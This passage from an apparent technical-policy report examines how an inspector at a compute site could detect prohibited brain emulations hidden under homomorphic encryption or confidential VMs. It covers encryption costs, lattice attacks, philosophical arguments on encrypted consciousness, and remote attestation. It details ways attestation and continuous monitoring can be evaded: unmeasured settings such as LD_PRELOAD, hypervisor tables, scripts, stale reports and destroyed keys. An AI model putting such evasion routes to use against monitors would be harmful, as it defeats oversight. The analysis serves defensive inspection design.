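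That comparison puts Bel-0 at a disadvantage because it cannot yet serve several users together. Belfort estimates that if it could, one B200 could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar. If the chip rents for $4 an hour, this is about 3 tokens a second, or 25 for eight chips, and the loss falls to about 4,000-fold.

HEIR, Google's compiler for turning ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data, showed a similar slowdown on a much smaller task. Kun, who works on HEIR, reports that a fraud detector took about 2 seconds on encrypted data and 0.5 milliseconds on readable data, a 4,000-fold slowdown on the same kind of processor. This model was small enough to need no bootstrapping. A 10-layer network that detects a spoken word took 20 minutes on encrypted data. Kun also mentions a slowdown of only 50-fold for a recommendation model, but the encrypted run used a graphics processor and the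 unencrypted run used an ordinary one, so that figure understates the slowdown from encryption.

An emulation would probably take more computation than these examples suggest. Llama's parameters are public and the fraud detector's are not private, so a server can multiply encrypted data by unencrypted numbers. An emulation's parameters are the strengths of the connections between its neurons, which hold much of what makes it a particular person. A tenant hiding an emulation would have to encrypt these too. The server would then have to multiply ciphertexts together, which takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number.

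### An encrypted emulation at the example site

A 10,000-fold overhead is a reasonable middle figure for homomorphic encryption. The example site performs 10^19 operations a second, so under encryption it would do only 10^15 useful operations a second. An emulation at the spiking level needs 10^18 by the roadmap's estimate, so it would run at a thousandth of normal speed, and one hour of its experience would take about 42 days. The table shows how this changes with the overhead, for the whole site and for the tenant who rents 1,000 accelerators.

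| Cost of encryption | An hour of experience on the whole site | On 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 4 days | 42 days |
| 10,000-fold | 42 days | 14 months |
| 100,000-fold | 14 months | 11 years |

Using a universal circuit to hide the program as well would lengthen the 42 days to nearly six years. If an emulation needs the electrophysiology level, the whole site would take almost four months to produce one second of emulation.

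Memory would make matters worse. Smart gives typical sizes for BGV, a scheme closely related to CKKS: polynomials with up to 65,536 coefficients, each about 1,024 bits long. A CKKS ciphertext made of two such polynomials takes up about 17 megabytes and holds some 32,000 numbers, so each number occupies about 512 bytes. At one number per connection, 10^15 connections would need 512,000 terabytes, nearly 180 times the memory of all the site's accelerators. The tenant could store idle data more compactly but would have to expand it before each use.

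The price would also deter most people. At $4 an hour for each accelerator, 42 days on the whole site would cost about $40 million. A TEE would hide the same emulation at nearly full speed for little more than the ordinary rent. For now, anyone who wants to hide a prohibited mind has good reason to choose a TEE. FHE would attract only someone who distrusted every chip maker and could accept an extremely slow emulation.

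That could change within years. Belfort plans a model designed for encrypted computing in 2027, then dedicated hardware, and aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029. Because companies' own machines often sit idle, Belfort could meet this target even if encrypted computing remained much slower than ordinary computing. Kun also expects more from specialised chips than from graphics processors. If the computing overhead fell to 1,000-fold and the site grew to ten times its present size, an encrypted emulation could run at a tenth of normal speed, provided the site had enough memory.

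### Could someone break the encryption?

The inspector might also hope that the encryption can be broken. LWE is one of a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In plain LWE the table **A** has no pattern. With 65,536 unknowns it would have at least 4.3 billion entries, too many for practical FHE. Schemes like CKKS generate the whole table from one polynomial, so each row is a shifted copy of the row above with some signs changed. The server then stores 65,536 numbers instead of billions and can multiply much faster, but the repeated pattern also gives an attacker something to exploit.

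On the day Bel-0 appeared, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits it. Anthropic had briefed a panel of cryptographers, whose conclusions appear in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). When the rank (the number of polynomial components) is fixed, the algorithm runs in time *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* is the ring degree (the number of coefficients in each polynomial). This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than an exponential. As *n* rises from 256 to 65,536, *n*^(log₂ *n*) rises from 2^64 to 2^256, while 2^*n* rises from 2^256 to 2^65,536.

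In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that nobody can still assume these structured problems are hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm's constants make it impractical even on a large machine. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes Aaronson's later update, which adds that the running time grows exponentially with the rank.

NIST's new encryption and signature standards, which rest on structured lattices, are partly protected from this attack. CIRG explains that the speed-up over older attacks grows with the ring degree, whereas the two main standards keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank to reach higher security. Against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also notes that the attack helps only at extremely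 large degrees, while standardised schemes use 256, 512 or 1,024.

FHE schemes have much larger rings. Smart gives sizes of 32,768 to 65,536 for BGV, though less than 2,048 for TFHE, which is designed for fast bootstrapping. CKKS also uses the lowest possible rank, so it is closer to the cases where the new algorithm improves most.

FHE is still not an easy target. It needs a large *q* to leave room for noise, and Smart points out that raising *q* alone makes LWE easier to solve. Designers enlarge the ring to compensate, and usually stop when the best known attack would take about 2^128 operations. The new algorithm would help the inspector only if it took fewer. If the constant hidden in its formula were 1, it would need 2^256 operations at degree 65,536. CIRG's figure for the standards implies a constant above 15, but that figure is for a higher rank, so the constant does not carry over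 to CKKS. No one has published an estimate of how much computation the attack would take against FHE, and CIRG expects the algorithm to improve.

Attacks that need no quantum computer have advanced too. CIRG mentions recent ones that run in slightly less than exponential time and rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, derives one such attack. The attack's hidden overhead is so large that the note gives no problem size at which it would overtake existing methods.

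Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, advises choosing parameters large enough to withstand further progress by AI. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded a company that sells FHE products, but this advice would raise that company's costs, because larger parameters mean larger ciphertexts and slower calculation. Aaronson expects the field to fall back on lattices without structure, which CIRG says Anthropic's other results make more trustworthy. FHE would then lose the compact tables that make it usable. A better attack would therefore help the inspector even if every tenant responded in time, because either response would slow encrypted emulations further.

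### Finding the key, or keeping the ciphertext

An inspector who cannot break the encryption can look for whoever holds the key. The host never needs the key, so it may be in another country. Belfort notes that each request still reveals its network address to the server, and an inspector could trace those addresses to the person who reads the results. The key is easy to hide because a computer can regenerate it from a 32-byte seed, which fits on a slip of paper as 64 characters. A tenant could also keep the key inside a TEE, perhaps at the same site, and the inspector would then face the obstacles that a TEE presents.

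A careless tenant might reveal the secret key *s* by releasing decrypted numbers. CKKS decryption computes *c*₀ + *c*₁*s* = *m* + *e*, and Li and Micciancio pointed out in 2021 that anyone who has the ciphertext and the exact decrypted numbers can solve this equation for *s*. Developers can prevent this by rounding the numbers or adding fresh noise before releasing them.

A key holder can cooperate without revealing all their data. If someone had written a test that recognised a prohibited mind from its data, the inspector could run it on the ciphertext without the key, but the result would also be encrypted. The key holder could then decrypt the result, a single bit, and prove mathematically that they had decrypted it correctly. Innocent tenants would keep their data private, and the inspector would know to investigate anyone who refused.

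In the worst case, nobody holds the key. A tenant could encrypt a brain emulation together with a simulated world, start the program and destroy the key. The emulation would need no outside input and send no output, so inspectors would have no traffic to follow. The server would keep running for as long as somebody paid the bill, and no court order could make the data readable.

The inspector can still keep the ciphertext in case someone learns to read it. The full state might be too large to copy, but a sample and the evaluation keys would be enough, since an attack that recovered the secret key would expose everything encrypted under it. If the tenant later switched to stronger encryption, that would not protect the copy the inspector already had. The wait might last decades, and any victim would get no help in the meantime.

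Stopping the machine would do less damage than with a TEE, where cutting the power destroys the memory key. A host can save an entire FHE workload, shut it down and resume it years later using only the ciphertext and the evaluation keys. The host or the inspector could also use these files to start a second copy, without knowing whether the workload was a person.

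## Deciding whether an encrypted computation could be a mind

How much an inspector should worry about a workload under FHE depends partly on whether encryption stops an emulation from having experiences. If it does, the workload cannot contain anyone in torment, and the inspector can move on to other machines. If it does not, a tenant could torment someone inside a computation that the inspector cannot read. The answer matters less for unauthorised copies, because a law could forbid copying a person whether or not the copy feels anything.

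### Aaronson's brain with its key in another galaxy

Aaronson's 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a thought experiment that he credits to a former student, Andy Drucker. Someone runs a homomorphically encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Aaronson asks whether it is still producing your consciousness.

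Aaronson questions the common view that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a conscious person would obviously be conscious too. He argues that this stops seeming obvious once someone asks which simulations are accurate enough. Two hard cases are the encrypted brain and a gigantic table that lists a brain's response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds.

Aaronson explores an extra condition for consciousness, without claiming to know that it is right. A conscious system would have to keep amplifying microscopic events into lasting, irreversible records. It might also lack what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", a description that an outsider could copy without destroying the system and use to predict it. An encrypted brain might not meet the condition, because the microscopic events would not be encrypted and would leak information. But a readable emulation on ordinary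 chips would not meet it either, since anyone with access can copy its software exactly. The condition therefore gives an inspector no reason to treat encrypted emulations differently from readable ones.

Aaronson returned to the subject in 2022 in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, which relates a scenario from Daniel Gottesman, a quantum computing theorist. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but not the private key that would decrypt them. She uploads her brain, encrypts the emulation with the same public key and has a computer run the emulation as it reads the emails. Inside the encryption, Alice apparently reads them as plain text. She cannot bring the contents out, because that would take as long as breaking the encryption. Running the computation backwards would bring her back, but without any memory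 of the emails.

Aaronson argues from the scenario that it is absurd to say Alice has outperformed ordinary computers. To an outside observer, the machine has done nothing unusual. Whether anyone has read the emails depends on whether the encrypted Alice counts as a person, which is a question for philosophers of mind.

### Taylor's argument, step by step

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, turned the thought experiment into an argument with explicit premises. It uses three sets. *P* contains the possible states of the physical universe, and *M* the possible mental states of everyone in it, chiefly their beliefs. *R* contains the possible states of reality as a whole, which may include facts that physics cannot reach, such as whether the universe is itself a simulation. Two functions pick out the physical and mental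 sides of reality:

*f*: *R* → *P*,  *g*: *R* → *M*

Taylor assumes that each physical state comes with exactly one mental state. There is then a third function, *h*: *P* → *M*, with *h*(*f*(*r*)) = *g*(*r*) for every state of reality *r*. The physical facts settle the mental facts, but working out *h* might take far too long for anyone to do it. The rest of the argument tries to show that it sometimes would:

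1. A digital computer running a brain emulation can be conscious.
2. FHE can withstand any attack that physics allows in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length.
3. Encrypting a conscious emulation leaves it conscious if the key is nearby.
4. Moving the key far away makes no difference.
5. Destroying the key makes no difference.
6. The encrypted mind therefore knows things that nobody could efficiently compute from the complete physical state of the universe.

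Taylor gives several reasons for accepting digital minds. If no computer could reproduce a brain's behaviour, physics would have to involve something that no computer can reproduce, which seems doubtful. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the mainstream view that a computer could in principle simulate the brain. It cites a calculation that quantum states in the brain break down within 10^−13 seconds, while neural activity takes a thousandth of a second or more. Taylor also borrows an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose someone gradually replaces a brain with a simulation that behaves identically. If the simulation had no experiences, the person's experiences would have to fade or suddenly stop during the replacement, without affecting anything they said.

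Nobody has proved that FHE is secure, but Taylor's premise survives Anthropic's new quantum algorithm, because quasi-polynomial time is still longer than polynomial time.

Encryption hides nothing in practice when the key is kept beside the machine. Taylor compares such encryption to a virtual machine, one more layer of software between the emulation and the chip. In one example, a company encrypts the emulations it employs so that their work gets done without anyone experiencing it. That work might include writing papers about consciousness. Taylor doubts that encryption could remove the experience and leave the work unchanged. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing-list post, describes a hypothetical case in which someone sends an encrypted brain state to another person, who runs it for a simulated year and sends it back. The owner would then decrypt a brain with a year of new memories.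 Anyone who denied that the encrypted run was conscious would have to say that nobody had lived through that year.

Taylor then moves the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light year from the machine. If consciousness ended at some exact distance, moving the key back by a centimetre would restore it. If consciousness faded gradually, the fading would not affect the emulation's behaviour.

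Destroying a key that far away could not affect the machine for at least a year, since no influence travels faster than light. If the emulation's experience ended at once, it would depend on a distant event that had no effect on anything the emulation did. If somebody later guessed the key, the experience would presumably have to start again. The legal results would be odd too, because a tenant who burned the slip of paper with the key on it would both destroy evidence of the crime and end the victim's torment.

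If these premises hold, an encrypted emulation could look around a simulated room and know what was in it, while a being who knew the position of every particle in the universe could not work out the room's contents in polynomial time. Someone might object that this being could find the key by looking at the past, since somebody once generated it. Taylor answers that a mind's present experience should not depend directly on the distant past. A computer could also have started from random numbers that, by an enormous coincidence, encoded a mind, in which case nobody would ever have generated a key.

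### Three ways to accept the conclusion

Taylor offers three explanations of how a mind could know something that is so hard to compute from physics:

- **Mind exceeds reality.** Nobody could efficiently compute the mental facts even from a complete description of reality. Taylor finds this the least intuitive, because a very hard computation seems to produce the experience and has nowhere to take place.
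- **Reality computes more than physics.** Our universe might run on something more powerful than a quantum computer. Taylor's analogy is Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid in which patterns can act as computers. If creatures in it encrypted their messages with RSA, a quantum computer in our world could read them.
- **Reality contains more information than physics.** It might store high-level facts, such as what a computation represents, that a description of particles leaves out.

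Taylor leans towards the view that reality goes beyond physics in one of the last two ways. Either would contradict strict physicalism, the view that the only facts are physical facts.

J Bostock, replying to Taylor, finds the first option the most intuitive and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents quick to compute. In the thread under a copy of the post *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, another reader compares the encrypted mind to a rainbow. Physics fully determines how a rainbow looks to an observer, even if nobody could efficiently calculate this from the state of every particle in the air. The reader concludes that the slowness of a calculation limits what outsiders can know but adds nothing to what exists.

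Taylor replies that a rainbow may be easy to calculate, since nobody has encrypted it, and that any hard cases need the same explanation as the encrypted mind. Taylor also expects an efficient process to produce our experiences, and asks where a harder computation would happen. But the server has already done the computing that the emulation needs in order to think. Only an outsider who wants to translate its thoughts faces the harder problem. The critics therefore seem right that Taylor's argument does not refute physicalism. The inspector is such an outsider, however, and translating the thoughts is no easier if physicalism is true.

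### Critics who doubt that a simulation can be conscious

Some critics deny that digital minds are possible. *Consciousness* (2014) applies integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal powers of physical hardware. It compares a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend the space around the computer. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. If consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, a computer that reproduces that organisation would also reproduce the consciousness.

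An emulation might keep that organisation when unencrypted and lose it when encrypted. An encrypted server performs the same operations for silent neurons as for active ones, and it turns each signal into long calculations on polynomials. Someone could hold that an unencrypted emulation is conscious and an encrypted one is not, a position Taylor calls "picky quasi-functionalism". They would have to explain why the encrypted emulation still produces the same memories and work.

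Critics who think no digital computation can be a mind are objecting to the law itself, at least to its ban on tormenting digital minds. Their objection applies equally to unencrypted workloads, so it gives an inspector no special reason to ignore encrypted ones.

### One ciphertext, two experiences

In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach use homomorphic encryption to argue against the possibility of digital minds. They assume that a program that behaves exactly like a person also has that person's experiences, then try to derive a contradiction.

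Their scheme is a simplified, insecure relative of the 2010 one, without noise. A bit *x* becomes *c* = *x* + *pq*, and the remainder after dividing by the key *p* gives it back. They choose ciphertexts that work under two keys at once:

| Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |

If a server multiplies 10 by 16, it gets 160. Under key 3, 160 decrypts to 1, which is correct because the inputs decrypt to 1 and 1. Under key 5, 160 decrypts to 0, which is also correct because the inputs decrypt to 0 and 1. With larger primes, a whole program can run on two different inputs in this way.

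A single encrypted run could therefore simulate both a person hearing someone ask their name and that person watching a cat play with yarn. These would be very different experiences, but the physical computation is the same, so Wegloop and Vach conclude that it cannot be producing the one experience that the behaviour suggests. They reject the idea that the experience depends on which input the tenant encrypted. A random number generator could have produced the same ciphertext, they argue, so nobody could know which experience a run would create.

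The contradiction disappears if both experiences occur. Each ciphertext holds two bits, one in each remainder, and each multiplication updates both. Ordinary processors do something similar when they pack several numbers into one register and add to all of them with a single instruction.

Wegloop and Vach foresee this reply and argue that it would put minds almost everywhere, even in a box of shaken sand. One could choose grains whose positions encode the input to a brain simulation, then wait until they happened to encode the correct output. But the person choosing the grains would need to know that output already, and the same grains would not give the correct output for a different input. The encrypted program gives the correct output for any input under either key, so one can count two emulations in the ciphertext without counting any in the sand.

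So the argument does not rule out digital minds. Even if it showed that an emulation's experiences differ from a person's, the inspector could not dismiss the workload. Wegloop and Vach accept that simulations might have experiences of some unknown kind, and suggest it may sometimes be best to treat them as if they felt what a person would.

The double ciphertext also creates a practical problem, because a tenant could run a contented emulation and a tormented one together, then give the inspector only the key to the contented one. Cryptographers have extended the 2010 scheme to carry several messages in each ciphertext, each under its own secret prime, so this trick need not be limited to insecure examples. A second meaningful decryption would almost never arise by accident. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, while 8,000 terabytes of brain data could take 2^(6.4 × 10^16), so almost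 every wrong key would produce only noise, as Taylor notes in the discussion of the post.

### Giving an encrypted mind less weight

Under another proposal, an encrypted emulation is conscious but has less weight the longer its key is, because a mind's weight halves with each extra bit of information needed to locate it in the physical world. A 256-bit key would then reduce an emulation's weight by a factor of about 10^77, so an inspector could safely ignore it.

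This depends on how one measures information. A common measure is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer, however long it takes to run. A short program could try every key until one revealed an orderly brain, so a longer key would barely change the weight. The large discount returns if slow programs also count for less, as they do under the "speed prior" that Taylor uses. Trying 2^256 keys would then lower the weight about as much as adding 256 bits to the program.

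Even then, the moral results are hard to accept. A torturer could make the crime count for almost nothing by choosing a longer key, without changing what the victim thought or said. Leaving a copy of the key beside the machine would restore most of the victim's weight, because the key would then be easy to locate. This kind of weighting may help someone estimate which observer they are likely to be, but it has no obvious connection with how much an observer's pain matters.

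Vanessa Kosoy goes further in a comment on Aaronson's 2022 post, arguing that Alice would have no experiences inside the encryption, unless perhaps she knew the decryption key. Kosoy relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism* describes as the view that something exists if a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe, in any way. Under a test Kosoy adds, a program is running only if the physical history would differ when the program's output differed. Alice has to apply this test using her own knowledge of the world. Without the key, she cannot predict how her choices would change the encrypted data, so by her own model the program is not running.

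Kosoy offers this only as an informal sketch, and it has a serious problem. Alice might be conscious while reading the emails if she memorised the key before uploading herself, but she would not be if she had forgotten it, even though she would read the same words and react in the same way. A law based on this rule would protect victims only if they knew the key.

### Whether a readable brain is any easier to understand

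Bostock also suggests that encryption may matter less than it seems, because it only translates one set of states into another. An observer who could find the high-level pattern in a readable brain might find the same pattern in an encrypted one. The hard part would be finding the right abstraction. Another reader in the thread says brains are in effect already encrypted, since nobody can trace in detail how their wiring produces a conversation.

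A readable brain is hard to understand, but a third reader points out that an observer can watch its inputs and outputs and notice when it returns to a similar state. FHE removes these clues. The same bit can have many different ciphertexts, so an observer without the key cannot tell that a neuron has done the same thing twice. *Representation biases* (2025) uses homomorphic encryption to make the related point that a neural network can compute with a feature without storing it in any easily decoded form.

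If the server's instructions show that it is simulating neurons, the inspector may already have the right abstraction, but could not tell from that alone whether the emulation is in pain.

### What a perfect scan would miss

Suppose the inspector could record the state of every transistor at the example site. If Taylor is right about digital minds and encryption, the scan of an FHE workload could be a complete physical record of someone's torment, but nobody without the key could recognise that in any practical amount of time.

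At present such a crime would be small, because with a 10,000-fold overhead the whole site could produce only about nine hours of encrypted experience a year. Faster encryption would increase that total but would not make the victim easier to find.

A reader in the thread proposes that an observer could encrypt a copy of itself under the same key and examine the mind from inside. This resembles the digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman imagined, but the copy would be in Alice's position, able to see the crime but unable to report it.

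It could still intervene, because a server can change encrypted data without reading it. Let *x* be the emulation's state and *x*′ the same state with its pain signals set to zero. Let *t* be the encrypted result of a test that gives 1 for torment and 0 otherwise. The server can compute

(1 − *t*)*x* + *tx*′

The result is *x*′ if the test finds torment and *x* if it does not. Nobody outside learns which, so even a successful rescue would leave no evidence for a prosecution. Nobody has written such a test, and the inspector would also need to know how the tenant had arranged the data, which would be even harder to work out if the program were hidden.

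A law that lets inspectors act only after they find a mind would therefore fail against a tenant who uses FHE and destroys the key. The harm could well be real, because the arguments for ignoring encrypted emulations are weak if the law already treats readable ones as possible victims. Proof would have to come from a surviving key or from before the encryption, when someone had the brain data in readable form and chose a program to run it.

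## Requesting an attestation and checking it

The inspector cannot read a confidential virtual machine, but the chip running it can report what software the machine loaded. This mainly helps with TEEs, since the host of an FHE workload can usually see the program already.

On AMD and Intel servers, only software inside a confidential virtual machine can request a report about that machine, so neither the host nor the inspector can get one without the tenant's cooperation. Suppose the tenant with 1,000 accelerators agrees to answer the inspector's requests. The tenant may have nothing to hide, or may be running a prohibited mind and hoping to pass the inspection.

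### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has published an architecture for remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a set of roles, which map onto the example site as follows.

| Role | Task | At the example site |
|---|---|---|
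| Attester | Produces the evidence | The tenant's virtual machine and the chip it runs on |
| Endorser | Vouches that the chip measures and signs correctly | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The developer of the approved software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The inspector's own software, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do about the result | The inspector |

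A measurement is a hash of the loaded software, and the chip records and signs this hash. The inspector keeps an allowlist of acceptable measurements and rejects any other.

### One exchange from start to finish

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a complete attestation exchange on AMD servers. A user's phone carries it out before sending any messages to WhatsApp's private AI service. An inspector could follow almost the same steps.

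When the virtual machine starts, before anyone requests an attestation, a small separate processor inside the AMD chip hashes the machine's initial software, including the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a temporary file system. This hash is the launch measurement. The temporary file system holds the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it. The main file system contains a program called the attestation agent, which checks the application and adds its hashes to the evidence. Each stage checks the next before handing over control, so the launch measurement indirectly covers software that loads later.

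Some systems also keep a running record in a special register. Before each new stage starts, the previous one updates the register:

*M*(new) = hash(*M*(old), hash(next stage))

Software can add to this record but cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so a malicious stage cannot erase the previous stage's entry. Only a restart clears the register.

The exchange itself takes five steps:

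1. The inspector picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the virtual machine.
2. The attestation agent creates a new key pair. It then puts the nonce, the application's hashes and the chip's certificates into a bundle.
3. The agent gives the chip one hash of the new public key and another of the bundle.
4. The chip adds the launch measurement, its firmware versions and its security settings, then signs the whole report with a key unique to that chip.
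5. The agent sends the report and the bundle to the inspector.

The inspector then checks each part.

| Part of the report | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|
| Hashes from the agent | They match the bundle, the public key and the nonce that the inspector sent |
| Launch measurement | It is on the allowlist |
| Firmware versions | None is older than the inspector's minimum |
| Security settings | Debugging is off and the required protections are on |
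| Signature | The certificates lead to the chip maker's root key, and the maker has revoked none of them |

The nonce prevents someone from reusing an old report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's pre-launch audit, which found that reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the user. Without either, an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys, then run a fake server anywhere for as long as they liked. Meta now includes a number from the user's connection request in every report.

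Firmware versions matter because researchers have extracted encryption keys from old versions of AMD's firmware. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's software took the version number from the attestation report, where compromised firmware could write any number. The software now reads the versions from AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key. This is more reliable because the chip derives that key from a secret in its fuses combined with its firmware versions, so an update changes the key. Like all the other checks, this one depends on the maker being honest and having kept its root key safe.

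### Checking the evidence directly or through a service

RATS describes two routes for the evidence. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and has a verifier check it, much as an employer checks a job applicant's references. In the passport model, the attester first takes its evidence to a verifier, then shows the signed result to any relying party that asks.

The AI company Cohere uses both to host encrypted models for its customers. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, software on the customer's own machine sends a nonce to each AMD server and checks the evidence the server returns. For Intel servers, a service called Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for only a few minutes. The customer's software then checks Intel's signature on the token.

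The background-check model suits an inspector better because the inspector can apply their own allowlist and minimum firmware versions, and can keep the raw report in case of a dispute. The passport model lets a tenant keep the raw evidence private, but the inspector then has to rely on somebody else's checks. Intel's token contains the name and hash of the policy that Intel applied, so an inspector could insist on a particular policy.

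*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, distinguishes evidence that leads straight to the chip maker's root key from evidence that has passed through a service. Either the chip maker or the cloud company may run that service. An inspector should reject a service run by the cloud company, because the host would be helping to certify its own site.

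Even the direct route may involve an outside service. Cohere's software checks AMD's signatures itself but sends accelerator evidence to Nvidia's online service, which compares it with the expected values.

### Connecting accelerator evidence to the processor

The main processor's report does not directly measure the accelerators. Each Nvidia accelerator with a confidential mode has its own signing key and produces its own report on its firmware and settings.

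The inspector needs to know that all these reports belong together. Otherwise a tenant could combine a fresh report from a processor with old reports from accelerators that have since changed. Spina and colleagues propose calculating the accelerator's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, such as the inspector's nonce and the public key for the connection:

accelerator nonce = hash(inspector's nonce, public key)

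The inspector can repeat the calculation and check whether each accelerator signed the right number. This rules out old reports, but a tenant could still forward the number to accelerators in another building. The inspector has to rely on the measured software in the virtual machine to rule that out. In Meta's system, this software retrieves the accelerator's report, compares it with Nvidia's expected values and shuts the virtual machine down if anything is wrong. It also sets up the encrypted channel to the accelerator. If the inspector has approved that software, the launch measurement shows that these checks are in place.

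Designers can forget to include security checks on accelerators. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the auditors found that WhatsApp's system at first had none. An inspector who looked only at the processor's report would have seen nothing wrong.

Spina and colleagues would require a report from every accelerator, and a single failure would fail the whole machine. At eight accelerators per server, the tenant uses 125 servers, so one full round of checks would produce 1,125 reports, one from each accelerator and one from each server. Repeating the round every minute would produce about 1.6 million reports a day. A computer can easily check that many signatures, but even a tiny rate of false alarms would give the inspector many to investigate.

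### What a valid report proves

If every check passes, the inspector knows that a genuine chip, with acceptable firmware, loaded exactly this software and signed the report at about this time.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after the inspector chose the number, and that the chip may have recorded the report's contents much earlier. For example, if a virtual machine starts in March and the inspector sends a nonce in November, the report will still contain the launch measurement from March.

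The report also doesn't show whether the software is harmless. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that a hash means little to a customer until someone connects it to something real, such as an audit of the code. Even when the inspector knows exactly what the approved software does, a valid report can mislead in three ways.

### Settings outside the measurement

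A program's behaviour depends on its settings as well as its code. WhatsApp's system loaded some settings files after the chip took its measurement. Trail of Bits found that a malicious employee could have used these files to set LD_PRELOAD, a Linux option that makes a program load an extra file of code when it starts. The extra code could have copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation report would still have been valid.

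A tenant could do the same to an inspector. The measured program might be an approved weather model with a setting that makes it also load a neuron simulator. The launch measurement would still match the approved weather model.

The host can also supply misleading settings. When a virtual machine starts, the hypervisor gives it a set of tables describing the available hardware. In WhatsApp's system, the measurement did not cover these tables. A malicious hypervisor could therefore have described a fake device and tricked the virtual machine into giving it access to protected memory. The device could have read and written this memory, so a host could have used it to insert new code into a program that had already passed inspection.

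The remedy is to measure every input or have the measured software treat it as untrusted. Meta's software now rejects dangerous options like LD_PRELOAD, and its start-up code verifies the hardware tables, so that tampering with them changes the measurement.

Inspectors can look for such gaps themselves. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, which means giving a system bad inputs. An inspector could start a copy of the approved software many times, changing one setting or table each time. The altered copy should either refuse to run or produce a different measurement. If it does neither, somebody could use that setting or table to change the program unnoticed. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that the audit took 12 weeks and found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta fixed 16 before the launch and partly fixed four more. An inspector should expect a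 similar amount of work for each complicated program on the allowlist.

AI developers often leave a model's weights out of the launch measurement because hashing them would delay start-up. Spina and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that decryption reveals any change, then adding their hash to the evidence. An inspector could require the same for any large file, including one that might hold a brain. The hash would show whether the tenant had loaded the declared file, but the inspector would still need to know what the file contained.

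### Software that changes after start-up

While a virtual machine runs, every report contains the same launch measurement, even if an attacker has since broken in or the tenant's program has downloaded and run another program. A tenant could also shut down the approved virtual machine after the inspector's check and start a different one on the same server.

Spina and colleagues therefore want attestation to continue as long as a workload runs. In their design, monitoring software inside the virtual machine compares the running system with what the inspector expects. Some of its checks would help against a tenant hiding an emulation, but all have gaps.

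| What the monitor checks | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of important kernel tables | An intruder redirecting the kernel's basic functions | Changes made through the kernel's own tracing tools |
| A log of programs loaded since start-up | A neuron simulator that was not in the approved software | Scripts, and code that a program generates as it runs |
| Network connections | Contact with an unapproved server | Data hidden in traffic to an approved one |
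| Patterns of activity | A program behaving unlike its past self | A program that imitates its usual pattern |

Scripts may be the largest gap. Many scientific programs, including neuron simulators, take their instructions from Python scripts. The log would record that the virtual machine had loaded Python, an ordinary program, but might not record which script Python was running. The inspector could require approved software to accept only scripts whose hashes are on a list. That would be a nuisance for researchers who change their scripts many times a day.

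The monitor must also be outside the tenant's control. Spina and colleagues consider a customer with valid credentials who tries to install tampered software. They let the platform's supplier set the expected values for the kernel and the monitor, and the customer cannot override those values. In an inspection, the inspector would set them. The monitor can then do its comparisons inside the virtual machine and send out only a signed verdict, which protects an innocent tenant's privacy.

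The draft's suggested default is one check every 60 seconds, which operators can change. No response for twice the interval (two minutes by default) counts as a failure. A restart cancels all earlier results, and the virtual machine must pass a full attestation before anyone trusts it again. A missing response does not prove that the tenant is guilty, since the host can cut the network connection or stop the virtual machine.

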